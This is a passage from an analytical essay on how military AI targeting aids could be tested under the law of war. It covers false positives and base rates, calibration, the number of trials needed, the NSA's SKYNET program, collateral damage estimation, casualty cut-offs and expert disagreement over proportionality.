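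To measure distinction, testers have to break it into steps and count the mistakes at the steps where an answer is plainly right or wrong, because distinction as a whole has no error rate.

### What testers can score

Wolf's stages of target verification give a workable division, though only some of them produce answers that a tester can mark.

| Stage | Example of an answer | What testers can count | Source of the right answer |
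|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Active members of armed group X are lawful targets. | Nothing, except how far lawyers agree | Legal argument |
| Classification | This warehouse is an ammunition store. | Civilian buildings flagged, military buildings missed | Inspection, reliable intelligence or a staged scene |
| Identification | The man at the door is the man on the list. | Wrong matches, missed matches | People whose identity the tester knows |
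| Location | He is in this house now. | False alerts, errors of distance, out-of-date positions | Known positions at known times |

Classification can go wrong in two ways that need different tests. Wolf separates the features that make something a lawful target from proxy features, which tend to accompany them. A man carrying munitions for an armed group is targetable because of what he is doing, so software that detects the carrying detects the legal ground for targeting him. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targetable for belonging to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is good evidence of that in a war between regular armies. Where fighters wear no uniform, an aid has to combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone or address.

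Suppose the aid flags warehouses that trucks visit at night. Testers can check the video to see whether the trucks were there, and may find that 98 in 100 detections are correct. But if only 60 in 100 warehouses with night-time trucks hold ammunition, and the rest supply a morning market, then about 59 in 100 flags are right. Testers cannot get the 60 in 100 figure from the video, because somebody has to know what is inside the buildings. A supplier who reports only the detection figure leaves out how reliably night-time trucks indicate ammunition.

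Proxies such as patterns of behaviour can be badly misleading when applied to aid agencies. According to an article on protected emblems in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, humanitarian workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store goods in secure compounds and communicate heavily, all of which could resemble the behaviour of an armed group. They also use many logos besides the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect. It is at least easy to test whether a targeting aid recognises those emblems and logos, because the tester knows which vehicle carries which.

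Identification and location are also easier to score than membership of a group, because testers can create the right answers themselves. They can give phones to a few hundred volunteers, record where each one goes, and count how often the software wrongly reports that someone is at home. This test is not fully realistic, because volunteers keep the phones with them and do not hide, while people in a war lend handsets to relatives and move house. For face matching, testers can repeat the trial while varying how close a match the software requires.

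### The measures, worked through one town

A targeting aid can produce false positives, which are civilian objects it marks as targets, and false negatives, which are real targets it misses. If 1 per cent of the buildings in a town of 100,000 buildings were military objectives, an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time on military and civilian buildings alike would miss about 50 of the 1,000 military objectives and wrongly mark about 4,950 of the 99,000 civilian buildings as targets.

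| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military buildings | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilian buildings | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the aid finds, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags, here 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The aid flags 5,900 buildings and 950 of them are military, so its precision is about 16 per cent, and about five in six flagged buildings are civilian. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of this town's buildings correctly.

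The cause is the base rate, the share of military buildings in the town. There are so many civilian buildings that wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces more false flags than correct ones. If the aid improves to 99 per cent accuracy on civilian buildings, it still wrongly flags 990 of them, and precision rises only to about 49 per cent. For 95 flags in 100 to be right, it could wrongly flag only 50 of the 99,000 civilian buildings, about one in 2,000.

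If the original aid were used in an enemy garrison where half of the buildings are military, it would flag 475 buildings correctly and 25 wrongly for every 1,000 it examined. Its precision would be 95 per cent with no change to the software. A test set with equal numbers of military and civilian buildings would give the same figure, which would overstate the aid's precision in places where a smaller share of buildings are military. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a test to a town if the buildings look alike, but precision must be recalculated for each place.

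A second source of evidence helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another sensor with the same 95 per cent accuracy, applied to the 5,900 flagged buildings, would correctly confirm about 903 military buildings and wrongly confirm about 248 civilian ones, raising precision to 78 per cent. If the second sensor also relies on detecting trucks at night, it will mostly repeat the first sensor's errors.

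Readers have to check which error rate an author means. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" sometimes for the share of non-targets that a method flags and sometimes for the share of flags that are wrong. In the town, the first is 5 per cent and the second is 84 per cent. Defense One (2024) repeats an error rate of nearly 10 per cent for Lavender, and readers have to check whether this means 10 per cent of the people on a list or 10 per cent of Gaza's civilians, which would be far more people.

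The US National Security Agency met the base-rate problem on a larger scale in 2012. Its slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for al-Qaida couriers among some 55 million phones in Pakistan, based on how their owners travelled and called. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, the best early version wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other phones, which could mean about 99,000 people, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, the program would have found 500 of them, and one flag in 200 would have been right. More training data cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still produce 4,400 wrong flags, about nine in ten of the total.

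The slides identify the probable owner of one top-scoring phone as Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Reporters who cover a conflict travel much as couriers do. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautions that outsiders do not know what the agency did with the results, and that the government apparently did not treat every match as a threat. The slides therefore show how a list can fill with civilians, but not that anyone attacked the people on it.

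### Scores, thresholds and calibration

The threshold that a force sets for an aid's scores affects both how many civilians the aid wrongly flags and how many real targets it misses. Wolf gives the example of a pattern of proxy features that half of the real targets display in full. Anyone who displays the full pattern has a 99 per cent probability of being a target. A force that requires the full pattern gets one wrong flag in a hundred but misses half of the targets. If it requires only 90 per cent of the features, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians. Figures for precision and recall therefore apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. If a commander lowers the threshold during an offensive, the aid's error rate will differ from the one in the test report. Testers can address this by publishing results across the whole range of thresholds.

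Scores also need calibration, meaning they should match how often the aid is right. Of the cases scored at 80 per cent, about 80 in 100 should be real targets. Wolf reads Lavender's reported ratings from 1 to 100 as probabilities of belonging to an armed group, but they are not necessarily probabilities, since software can rank people sensibly while all its numbers are too high. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental American missile-recognition program that performed far worse after a small change in conditions. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90 per cent.

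Even a well-calibrated score can become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a targeting aid on records in which half of the people were fighters. A score of 80 per cent then means that the evidence has multiplied the odds by four, from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. In a city where one adult in a hundred is a fighter, the same evidence moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, which is a probability of about 4 per cent. The screen still shows 80, so the officer reading it cannot tell the difference.

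### How many error-free trials?

Suppose testers run a targeting aid through n independent trials and find no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, they need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, n is about 3/p.

| Claim about the error rate | Error-free trials needed | Wrong targets among 13,000 if the rate is exactly this |
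|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 130 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 13 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 or 2 |

The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure. An aid that errs once in a hundred cases would pass the 299-trial test by luck one time in twenty. If the aid makes one error in the test, supporting the claim that its error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 473 trials, and with two errors it takes about 628.

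Thirteen thousand targets is a plausible number for a large campaign. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes American precision strikes in Iran in 2026 as faster than any in the country's modern history. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a force striking 13,000 targets should expect about 13 wrong targets and can be practically certain of at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of none, it would need an error rate of about four in a million, and testers would need about 760,000 error-free trials to support a claim that the error rate was that low.

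The trials must also measure the error rate in question. The calculation for 13,000 targets concerns the share of flags that are wrong, so each trial has to be a flag that someone then checks for correctness. If testers instead run the aid on 2,995 civilian buildings and it flags none, they have bounded the false-positive rate, the share of civilian buildings it flags, at 0.1 per cent. In the town, that rate could still produce 99 wrong flags and 950 right ones, so about 9 per cent of the flags would be wrong.

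Measuring recall also requires trials on real targets, which are often scarce. The National Security Agency had only seven phone identities belonging to known couriers. Finding four of them at a fixed setting would be compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 18 and 90 per cent. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports that Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised the small sample and said the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the program on its training records. The slides partly address the second criticism, because they show that in the early experiments the analysts held out each courier in turn and trained the program on the others.

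### What testing cannot reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied the same formula to flight computers, which must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the first failure would take more than a million years to appear if testers ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

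A targeting aid is easier to test than a flight computer, which takes in ten or more inputs a second. The aid answers far fewer questions, and nobody expects it to be wrong only once in a billion. Butler and Finelli accept that a system with few inputs can be tested quickly, but they add that somebody must decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes much longer than running the software. For a targeting aid, this checking is the largest part of the work. If analysts need two hours to establish what a building really was, 29,956 cases will take them about 60,000 hours, or more than thirty working years for one person. A force could do that for a major programme, but hardly for every new version of the software.

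*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, a period without failures gives only an even chance that an equally long period without failures will follow. If we count cases instead of hours, an aid that has passed 2,995 trials without error has a less than one in five chance of getting through the next 13,000 targets without error. An observer who starts with strong grounds for trusting the system can be more confident, but those grounds also need evidence.

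Fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that show up most often are removed first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command-and-control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so the count of error-free trials must restart after each change. Three decades later, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) still warned that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are often wrong.

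### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The trial counts hold only if the trials are independent, resemble the intended use, and are scored correctly. Video frames are often not independent. Three thousand frames from one flight may show forty buildings from slightly different angles, and an aid that is right about a building in one frame will probably be right in the next, so the test is closer to forty trials than three thousand. The counts also don't hold if a developer tests several versions and picks the best. If a developer tries ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, on separate sets of 299 cases, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass without error.

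Representative cases are harder to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini argue that test inputs must match real use statistically, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to compile a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, because terrain, population and the presence of civilians vary. Testers need only a fair sample of the cases in which the aid will be used, but they have to draw it before they know where the next war will be. If the data in use differ from the test data, a problem called distribution shift, a correct calculation can become irrelevant.

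An average can also hide the errors that matter most. If one building in a hundred is a clinic and the aid wrongly flags a tenth of all clinics, those errors add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate. A force that wants assurance about clinics, schools and relief depots needs a separate error rate for each. At 2,995 trials per combination of building type and terrain, testing twelve combinations would require almost 36,000 trials.

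### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Marking is most reliable where objects are military by nature, because testers who put a tank and a bulldozer in a field know for certain which is which. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, observes that when regular armies fight over equipment, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets largely means recognising tanks, aircraft and bunkers.

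Lawyers dispute what counts as membership of an armed group. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, agree with a number of states that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, apart from medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's guidance limits this to members with a "continuous combat function" and treats the others as civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Suppose an aid proposes 1,000 people, of whom 950 belong to the group and 380 of those have a continuous combat function. Its precision is 95 per cent under Schmitt and Schauss's definition and 38 per cent under the ICRC's. More data would not settle which figure is right, so a test report has to state which legal definition the markers used, and ideally give the result under both.

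Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities can be unclear in both fact and law. Schmitt and Schauss describe a man digging a hole beside a road, perhaps to plant a bomb, and an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp who may carry the weapon only because the area is lawless. Lawyers also disagree about when participation begins and ends. The marker therefore needs to know the man's purpose and the exact time, but a picture records neither. Houses pose a similar problem because one that stored weapons last month may hold none now.

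Forces often rely on their own earlier judgements instead. The National Security Agency's analysts assumed that phones picked at random did not belong to couriers, which was probably almost always true. They were also reassured that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when a random list of 500 would have contained fewer than one such phone. That result shows that the program's scores were consistent with the agency's existing suspicions. If the agency had suspected some people for bad reasons, such as their travel to conflict areas, repeating that mistake would have counted as a success for the program.

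Errors in the labels limit how low an error rate a test can verify. If analysts wrongly label 2 per cent of 2,995 cases, a perfect aid will disagree with them about 60 times and seem to have a 2 per cent error rate, so those labels can't verify a claim of 0.1 per cent. If the aid learned from the same analysts, it may share their mistakes, and the test will count some of its errors as successes. Testers can estimate how often the labels are wrong by having separate teams label the same cases without seeing each other's answers, but this will miss errors that the teams share because they relied on the same faulty report.

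Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, argues that legal writing has paid too little attention to how intelligence staff reach the level of certainty the law requires. This also matters for testing, because the quality of the labels depends on how the analysts worked. A test report should therefore describe the analysts' sources and how many cases they left out as too uncertain. If they left out the hard cases, the test doesn't show how the aid performs on them.

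### How accurate is enough?

The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is acceptable, so testers can't take a pass mark from it. Schmitt and Schauss note that attackers have always struck some targets despite some doubt. They reject a single threshold because they think the certainty required depends on the whole situation. Well-calibrated scores fit this approach better than one pass mark for the software, because they let an officer demand more certainty for a house than for a radar.

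The phrases governments use are just as hard to convert into numbers. American policy has at times required "near certainty" before some strikes outside active war zones, whereas the usual military standard is "reasonable certainty". Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law of war may require near certainty in some of those settings. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes an earlier proposal by the same writers for the American manual. It said officers should presume that a person is a civilian if most of the evidence points that way, or if they are not fairly confident otherwise.

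That proposal gives a rough minimum for people, and the same reasoning applies to buildings. When 16 or 49 per cent of flags are right, a flagged building is still more likely to be civilian than military if there is no other evidence, so an officer could not reasonably attack it on the flag alone. The accuracy an aid needs therefore depends on how the force uses its output. An aid that only directs surveillance can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong.

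It is unreasonable to demand an aid that never errs. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that using an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for armour could still be lawful if the enemy armour matters enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. This is a sound argument against a blanket ban, but it makes measurement more important, because a commander who does not know how often the weapon makes that mistake cannot judge the expected harm.

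### Comparison with human analysts

Human performance is an obvious candidate for the standard, since the law judges people by what a reasonable person would have done. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that an autonomous weapon should recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation, and Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compares such weapons with human soldiers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. By that reasoning, it would be perverse to reject an aid with a 2 per cent error rate if the analysts it replaces are wrong 5 per cent of the time.

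Wolf's account of precautions supports this comparison because it includes the choice between analysts alone and analysts with an aid among the stages at which a force must do everything feasible to avoid hitting civilians. If analysts make fewer errors without the aid, the force needs a military reason to use it. Fewer errors with the aid count in favour of using it, but the force must still improve the aid if it can easily do so. Matching human performance is therefore a minimum, and Article 57 may require more.

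The comparison also has to specify which humans the aid is measured against. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that an infantryman clearing a trench can tell whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter crew often cannot, and that the law requires less of the crew. An aid that reads phone records should not get credit for outperforming tired analysts who had two minutes per file if the force could have given them an hour. A fair comparison uses trained staff with access to the same sources and the time they would have had without the aid.

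An aid with the same error rate as analysts working alone, or even a lower one, can still lead to more civilian deaths if it produces more targets. Suppose analysts working alone propose 50 targets a month and 2 per cent are wrong, which is one wrong target a month. With an aid, the same staff propose 500 and 1 per cent are wrong. The rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen to five. Defenders of the aid can fairly argue that the extra strikes may shorten the war and that the law judges attacks one by one, but neither point justifies a claim that the aid has reduced harm to civilians, and the first is a prediction that needs its own evidence. Anyone making that claim should report the number of wrong targets as well as the rate.

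Software errors also tend to come in clusters. One analyst may mistake farm trailers for rocket launchers while a colleague does not. If the aid has learned to make the same mistake, it will repeat it in every village where it runs until somebody notices. Two methods with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks of making many errors in a single week. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple quantity that testers can measure directly, and clustering is a good reason to agree.

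Comparing the aid with human analysts also requires a large sample. Suppose analysts wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian buildings and the aid wrongly flags 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 2,300 civilian buildings for the analysts and another 2,300 for the aid. They could use fewer if both assessed the same buildings, provided the analysts did not see the aid's answers. Either way, someone who knows what the buildings are must mark the analysts' answers as strictly as the aid's.

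## Can proportionality be tested?

A tester can, at least in principle, find out whether a warehouse held ammunition by looking inside. Proportionality partly depends on similar facts, such as how many people were in the houses next door. But it also requires a judgement about whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and inspecting the site cannot show whether that judgement was right.

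### What an investigator can check

| Part of the assessment | What an investigator can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Civilians present | Video, phone records, interviews with residents |
| Reach of blast and fragments | Trials on a range, surveys of damaged buildings |
| Deaths and injuries | Hospital and burial records, witnesses |
| Damage to services | Hours without power, litres of water supplied, operations cancelled |
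| Military effect | Ammunition destroyed, enemy activity in the following days |
| Whether the harm is excessive | Nothing |

Military advantage is partly observable, but nobody can observe how many civilian lives it is worth. An investigator might learn that losing the warehouse stopped the armed group's shelling for three days, although this means estimating what the group would otherwise have done.

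An investigator may also find that a forecast was badly wrong. On 17 March 2017, an American air strike hit a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the general could have found out beforehand, not on how many people the forecast missed.

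Gillard (2018), writing for the British policy institute Chatham House, points out that "reasonably available" information varies with the attacker's resources, and that some attackers plan carefully while others decide in the heat of battle. Testers should therefore give an aid the data and time that its users will have, because good forecasts from a week of surveillance are weak evidence that it will forecast well from ten minutes of video.

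### How planners estimate civilian harm

Armed forces made these forecasts long before they had AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method and is an instruction that commanders had to apply when evaluating proportionality. A newer version dates from July 2024. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) run a five-day course that qualifies analysts to use the method.

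The method has five levels. At the first four, analysts use tables of how far each weapon's effects reach to see whether civilian buildings are within range, and look for ways to spare them. Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, so a strike that planners clear at a lower level has no casualty forecast to check against the outcome.

In outline, analysts multiply the floor area within the weapon's reach by the usual density of people in that kind of building, then by a casualty factor for the weapon. Suppose the houses near the warehouse have 2,000 square metres of floor, with 20 people per 1,000 square metres by day and 60 at night. If the casualty factor is 0.25, the estimate is 10 casualties at noon and 30 at midnight.

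These densities are averages, and the real number of people may be very different. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for Iraq in 2003 and later advised the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that planners had used historical census figures, which he was sure were very old. An AI aid could improve on this by estimating who is there from current phone data or video.

The estimate also assumes that the target is what the planners think it is. Under the 2015 instruction, confirming this was not mainly the estimating analyst's job. Voss lists mistaken identity among the causes of civilian deaths, along with unnoticed civilians and unexpected secondary explosions. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the warehouse really supplies a market and has 20 workers inside, all of whom would die, the expected number of civilian casualties rises from 10 to 12. Lawyers may treat that risk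 as a matter of distinction, but a forecast that leaves it out is too low.

Delayed effects are a larger omission. A calculation based on the weapon's reach covers only the people nearby when it lands. If the bomb also cuts a power line, a pumping station may stop, families may drink from the river, and a hospital may run out of generator fuel. People may then die weeks later and miles away. The American instruction assigned some indirect dangers, including chemical plumes and floods from broken dams, to specialist agencies, but casualty models often omit the effects of lost services.

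Many lawyers think planners must count a strike's later harm to civilians if it is foreseeable. To test an aid's forecast of that harm, investigators would have to follow the affected district for months and separate the effects of the strike from those of the rest of the war. If testers count only the deaths on the first day, an aid could score very well while failing to predict most of the harm.

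### Scoring the forecasts

An aid's forecast is more informative if it gives a range and a level of confidence instead of a single number. Suppose an aid gives 90 per cent ranges for the number of civilians in each of 200 buildings, and testers then establish the true numbers. About 180 of the ranges should contain the true number. If only 150 do (75 per cent), the aid is overconfident. Bad luck is an implausible explanation because, if the buildings are independent, an aid with accurate ranges would do this badly less than once in a million tests.

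The direction of the 50 misses also matters. If 42 buildings held more civilians than the top of the range and 8 held fewer than the bottom, the aid tends to underestimate, and commanders who rely on it will approve strikes that kill more people than they expected. If it overestimates, they will give up attacks they could lawfully have made. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the American model could therefore help both the force and civilians.

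Ranges can contain the true number 90 per cent of the time and still be useless. In a test on 200 houses, an aid could achieve this by giving a range of 0 to 500 people for 180 houses and absurd ranges for the other 20. Testers can penalise such ranges with the interval score, where lower is better. It adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing the true number. For a 90 per cent range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true number to the nearest end of the range. If 16 people are in a house, a range of 12 to 18 scores 6, a range of 0 to 40 scores 40, and a range of 4 to 10 scores 6 + 20 × 6 = 126.

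Results also depend on which buildings the testers include. Suppose every house holds five people, and the aid forecasts three half the time and seven the other half, so its average error is zero. If commanders strike only when the forecast is four or fewer, every house they strike will have a forecast of three but hold five people. The average error for all houses would not show this undercount, so testers should report the errors for approved strikes separately from the errors for all buildings.

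It is unclear how often armed forces make such comparisons. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that isolating how much a particular tool reduces civilian casualties was generally not practical, though the department said it routinely updates its method with strike analysis. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that statistics on effectiveness were practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ. Garlasco said that nobody checks anticipated deaths against actual ones, because ground investigations stopped in 2015.

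Lewis is right that the Pentagon could check the calibration of its estimates by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The spokesman has a point about prevention, because nobody knows how many people would have died without the tool, but this comparison does not require knowing that.

### Casualty cut-offs

The French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents collateral damage estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". For years, American forces paired the estimate with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the largest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander could accept without asking a superior.

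The practice grew out of a dispute on the first day of the Afghan war in 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people with him were not civilians. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who headed the drone operations cell that day, told Defense Daily that commanders wanted a number set in advance to settle such arguments. The limit was 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Whenever Gersten later asked the head of Central Command for permission to go as high as 15, the commander told him to do what he thought best.

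The cut-off determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Suppose it is five civilian deaths. An attack on a lone sentry that will probably kill two civilians is below the cut-off but may well be excessive, while a superior might lawfully approve an attack on a headquarters that will probably kill 20 civilians. The force chooses the number before anyone knows the military advantage of a particular attack, and can raise it in the middle of a war.

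Software can flawlessly compare a casualty forecast with a limit, so a supplier could report that its aid respected the limit in every trial without having tested proportionality. Casualty counts in general, including those used to score language models in simulated wars, have this weakness because they measure harm but not whether it was excessive.

Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that the cut-off can replace the legal judgement in practice, because a strike below it may go ahead without further steps to ensure its legality. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to better outcomes for civilians. Both may be right, since a low cut-off can restrain commanders even if it is a poor guide to whether a strike is lawful. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine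 in 2018, calling it neither effective nor useful.

### Experts who disagree

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose an aid correctly predicts that striking a warehouse at noon will kill ten civilians and stop an armed group's shelling for three days. An officer still has to decide whether ten deaths are excessive for that result, and two officers who accept both figures could disagree.

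*Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan et al., 2020) presented two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. It tested whether experts agreed with each other, responded to the factors that should matter, and resisted bias. Unlike the citizens, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group reached reasonable agreement in its judgements.

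According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The officers were answering a questionnaire, so the results do not show how either army behaves in war. The experiment used only two scenarios, so it also cannot show how often experts would agree across a wider range of cases. Presumably almost all would condemn killing 1,000 civilians to hit one sentry, for example. The experiment does show that experts can understand the rule and still disagree about where the limit lies.

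This disagreement makes it hard to score an aid against experts. Suppose ten experts name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept in a particular attack, and their answers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 40 and 100. Planners expect the attack to kill ten civilians, which six of the experts would call excessive and four would not. A tester who used the median limit, 6.5, would mark an aid wrong for accepting the attack, while one who used the average, 18.9, would mark it right. Whichever verdict the aid gives, at least four of the ten experts will disagree with it.

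Testers can still check sensitivity and resistance to bias without an agreed limit. If they double the expected civilian deaths and change nothing else, an aid that switches from "excessive" to "not excessive" has made a mistake on any view of the law. If they change only the order of the facts, its answer should stay the same. They can also use extreme cases on which nearly all experts agree. An aid that fails such tests is unfit to advise on proportionality, but two aids could pass even if one allowed ten times as many civilian deaths as the other.

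### Writing the rule as a formula

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to express proportionality in a form that a computer can apply. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system, parts of which could also serve as an aid. It treats an attack as proportionate if

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage, and p is the threshold above which harm is excessive. To obtain the first two, people would assign numbers to the possible results of attacks, and a model would learn to predict those numbers for new cases. The system would then weight each result by its probability.

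Kwik and colleagues would test the system in two parts. Testers would measure the accuracy of the sensors and predictions statistically. Other checks would establish whether the written legal tests match the law and whether the program applies them correctly. They do not claim that such a system is feasible.

The separation is useful because lawyers can examine a written rule before anyone relies on it. The formula, for example, chooses between weapons by picking the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a large bomb would cause harm of 10 for an advantage of 100, and a smaller one harm of 5 for an advantage of 45. The ratios are 0.10 and about 0.11, so the formula picks the large bomb, even though it does twice the harm. A lawyer who thinks this breaks the duty to minimise harm can point to the exact line at fault. Such a fault would be harder to find in an officer's intuition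 or a neural network.

But the formula does not settle when harm is excessive. The Protocol gives no value for p, and the meaning of any value depends on the scale people used to score harm and advantage. If they doubled all their harm scores, the same p would permit half as much harm. The choice of people also matters because, judging by the experiment, a system that learned from American officers might tolerate more civilian deaths than one that learned from Israeli officers. A statistical test could show how closely each system matched the officers it learned from, but not which officers were right.

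Designers also have to decide what counts as harm before the software can calculate anything, and that choice is partly legal. Maathuis (2026) builds a simulation from experts' rules, covering 54 combinations of circumstances, and compares a version that counts only physical harm with one that also counts psychological injury.

### Aids that supply only facts

Dorsey objects to reducing proportionality to numbers at all. Commanders may stop considering what a model omits if the software presents its answer as the optimal one. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, trace part of the appeal of quantifying proportionality to the principle itself, because both it and AI decision support build on cost-benefit analysis. If they are right, keeping software out of the final judgement would not by itself stop commanders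 from treating that judgement as arithmetic.

Dorsey's warning about lost context is persuasive, since the result will omit anything the designers did not measure. But Dorsey's claim that such systems cannot allow for uncertainty goes too far, because a 90 per cent range expresses uncertainty and testers can check whether it is too narrow. The danger is greater when the screen shows only a single number or a green light.

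One compromise is to have aids supply only facts. Taylor Woodcock, whose research the Asser Institute (2023) summarises, concludes that current systems cannot make the contextual and value-laden judgements that proportionality requires. Software could still help people find out who and what is near a target.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes such software from Palantir, an American data company. The software searches within a chosen distance of the target for schools, hospitals and housing, using a list of protected sites and any other data the user selects. An optional AI tool looks for signs of civilians in sources such as photographs and aid workers' reports, and users confirm or reject what it finds. Palantir's engineers say a human should still make the targeting decision.

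This division of labour suits testing, because testers can count the schools that a search missed. But it does not make the aid neutral. The list of protected sites can be out of date, and the user may choose too small a radius, so an empty result does not prove that no civilians are nearby. Even a correct number can act as an anchor, a first figure from which people adjust too little. An officer who has read "10 casualties" may raise the estimate only slightly on hearing that a family nearby is hosting a wedding. And if the software colours every strike below a cut-off green, it goes beyond supplying facts and recommends attacks.

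### Human judges are inconsistent too

Supporters of computed tests can reply that human judgement is no more reliable. Statman and colleagues found wide disagreement among the people whose judgement the software would supposedly replace. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also describes American units that relied too heavily on claims of self-defence and so bypassed their superiors' procedures for limiting civilian harm.

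The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from an AI aid. This may have been reasonable if they had grounds to think the officers were more accurate. But if the information was equally good, its source should not have affected their decision.

These findings are a good reason not to treat human judgement as a dependable standard, but a weaker argument for letting software judge. A program could apply the same threshold to every attack, and that threshold might be too permissive. The experts' disagreement also makes it harder to show that the program judges better than people do. Testers could establish that it forecasts harm more accurately or answers more consistently, but its threshold might still allow excessive harm.

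*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical response to the experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards, which are easier to audit. For a targeting aid, that means recording the forecast and its range, the alternatives the officer considered, and the officer's reasons for thinking the harm acceptable. An investigator could then compare the forecast with what happened, and another commander could examine the reasons.

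## How do armed forces test AI systems, and who checks the results?

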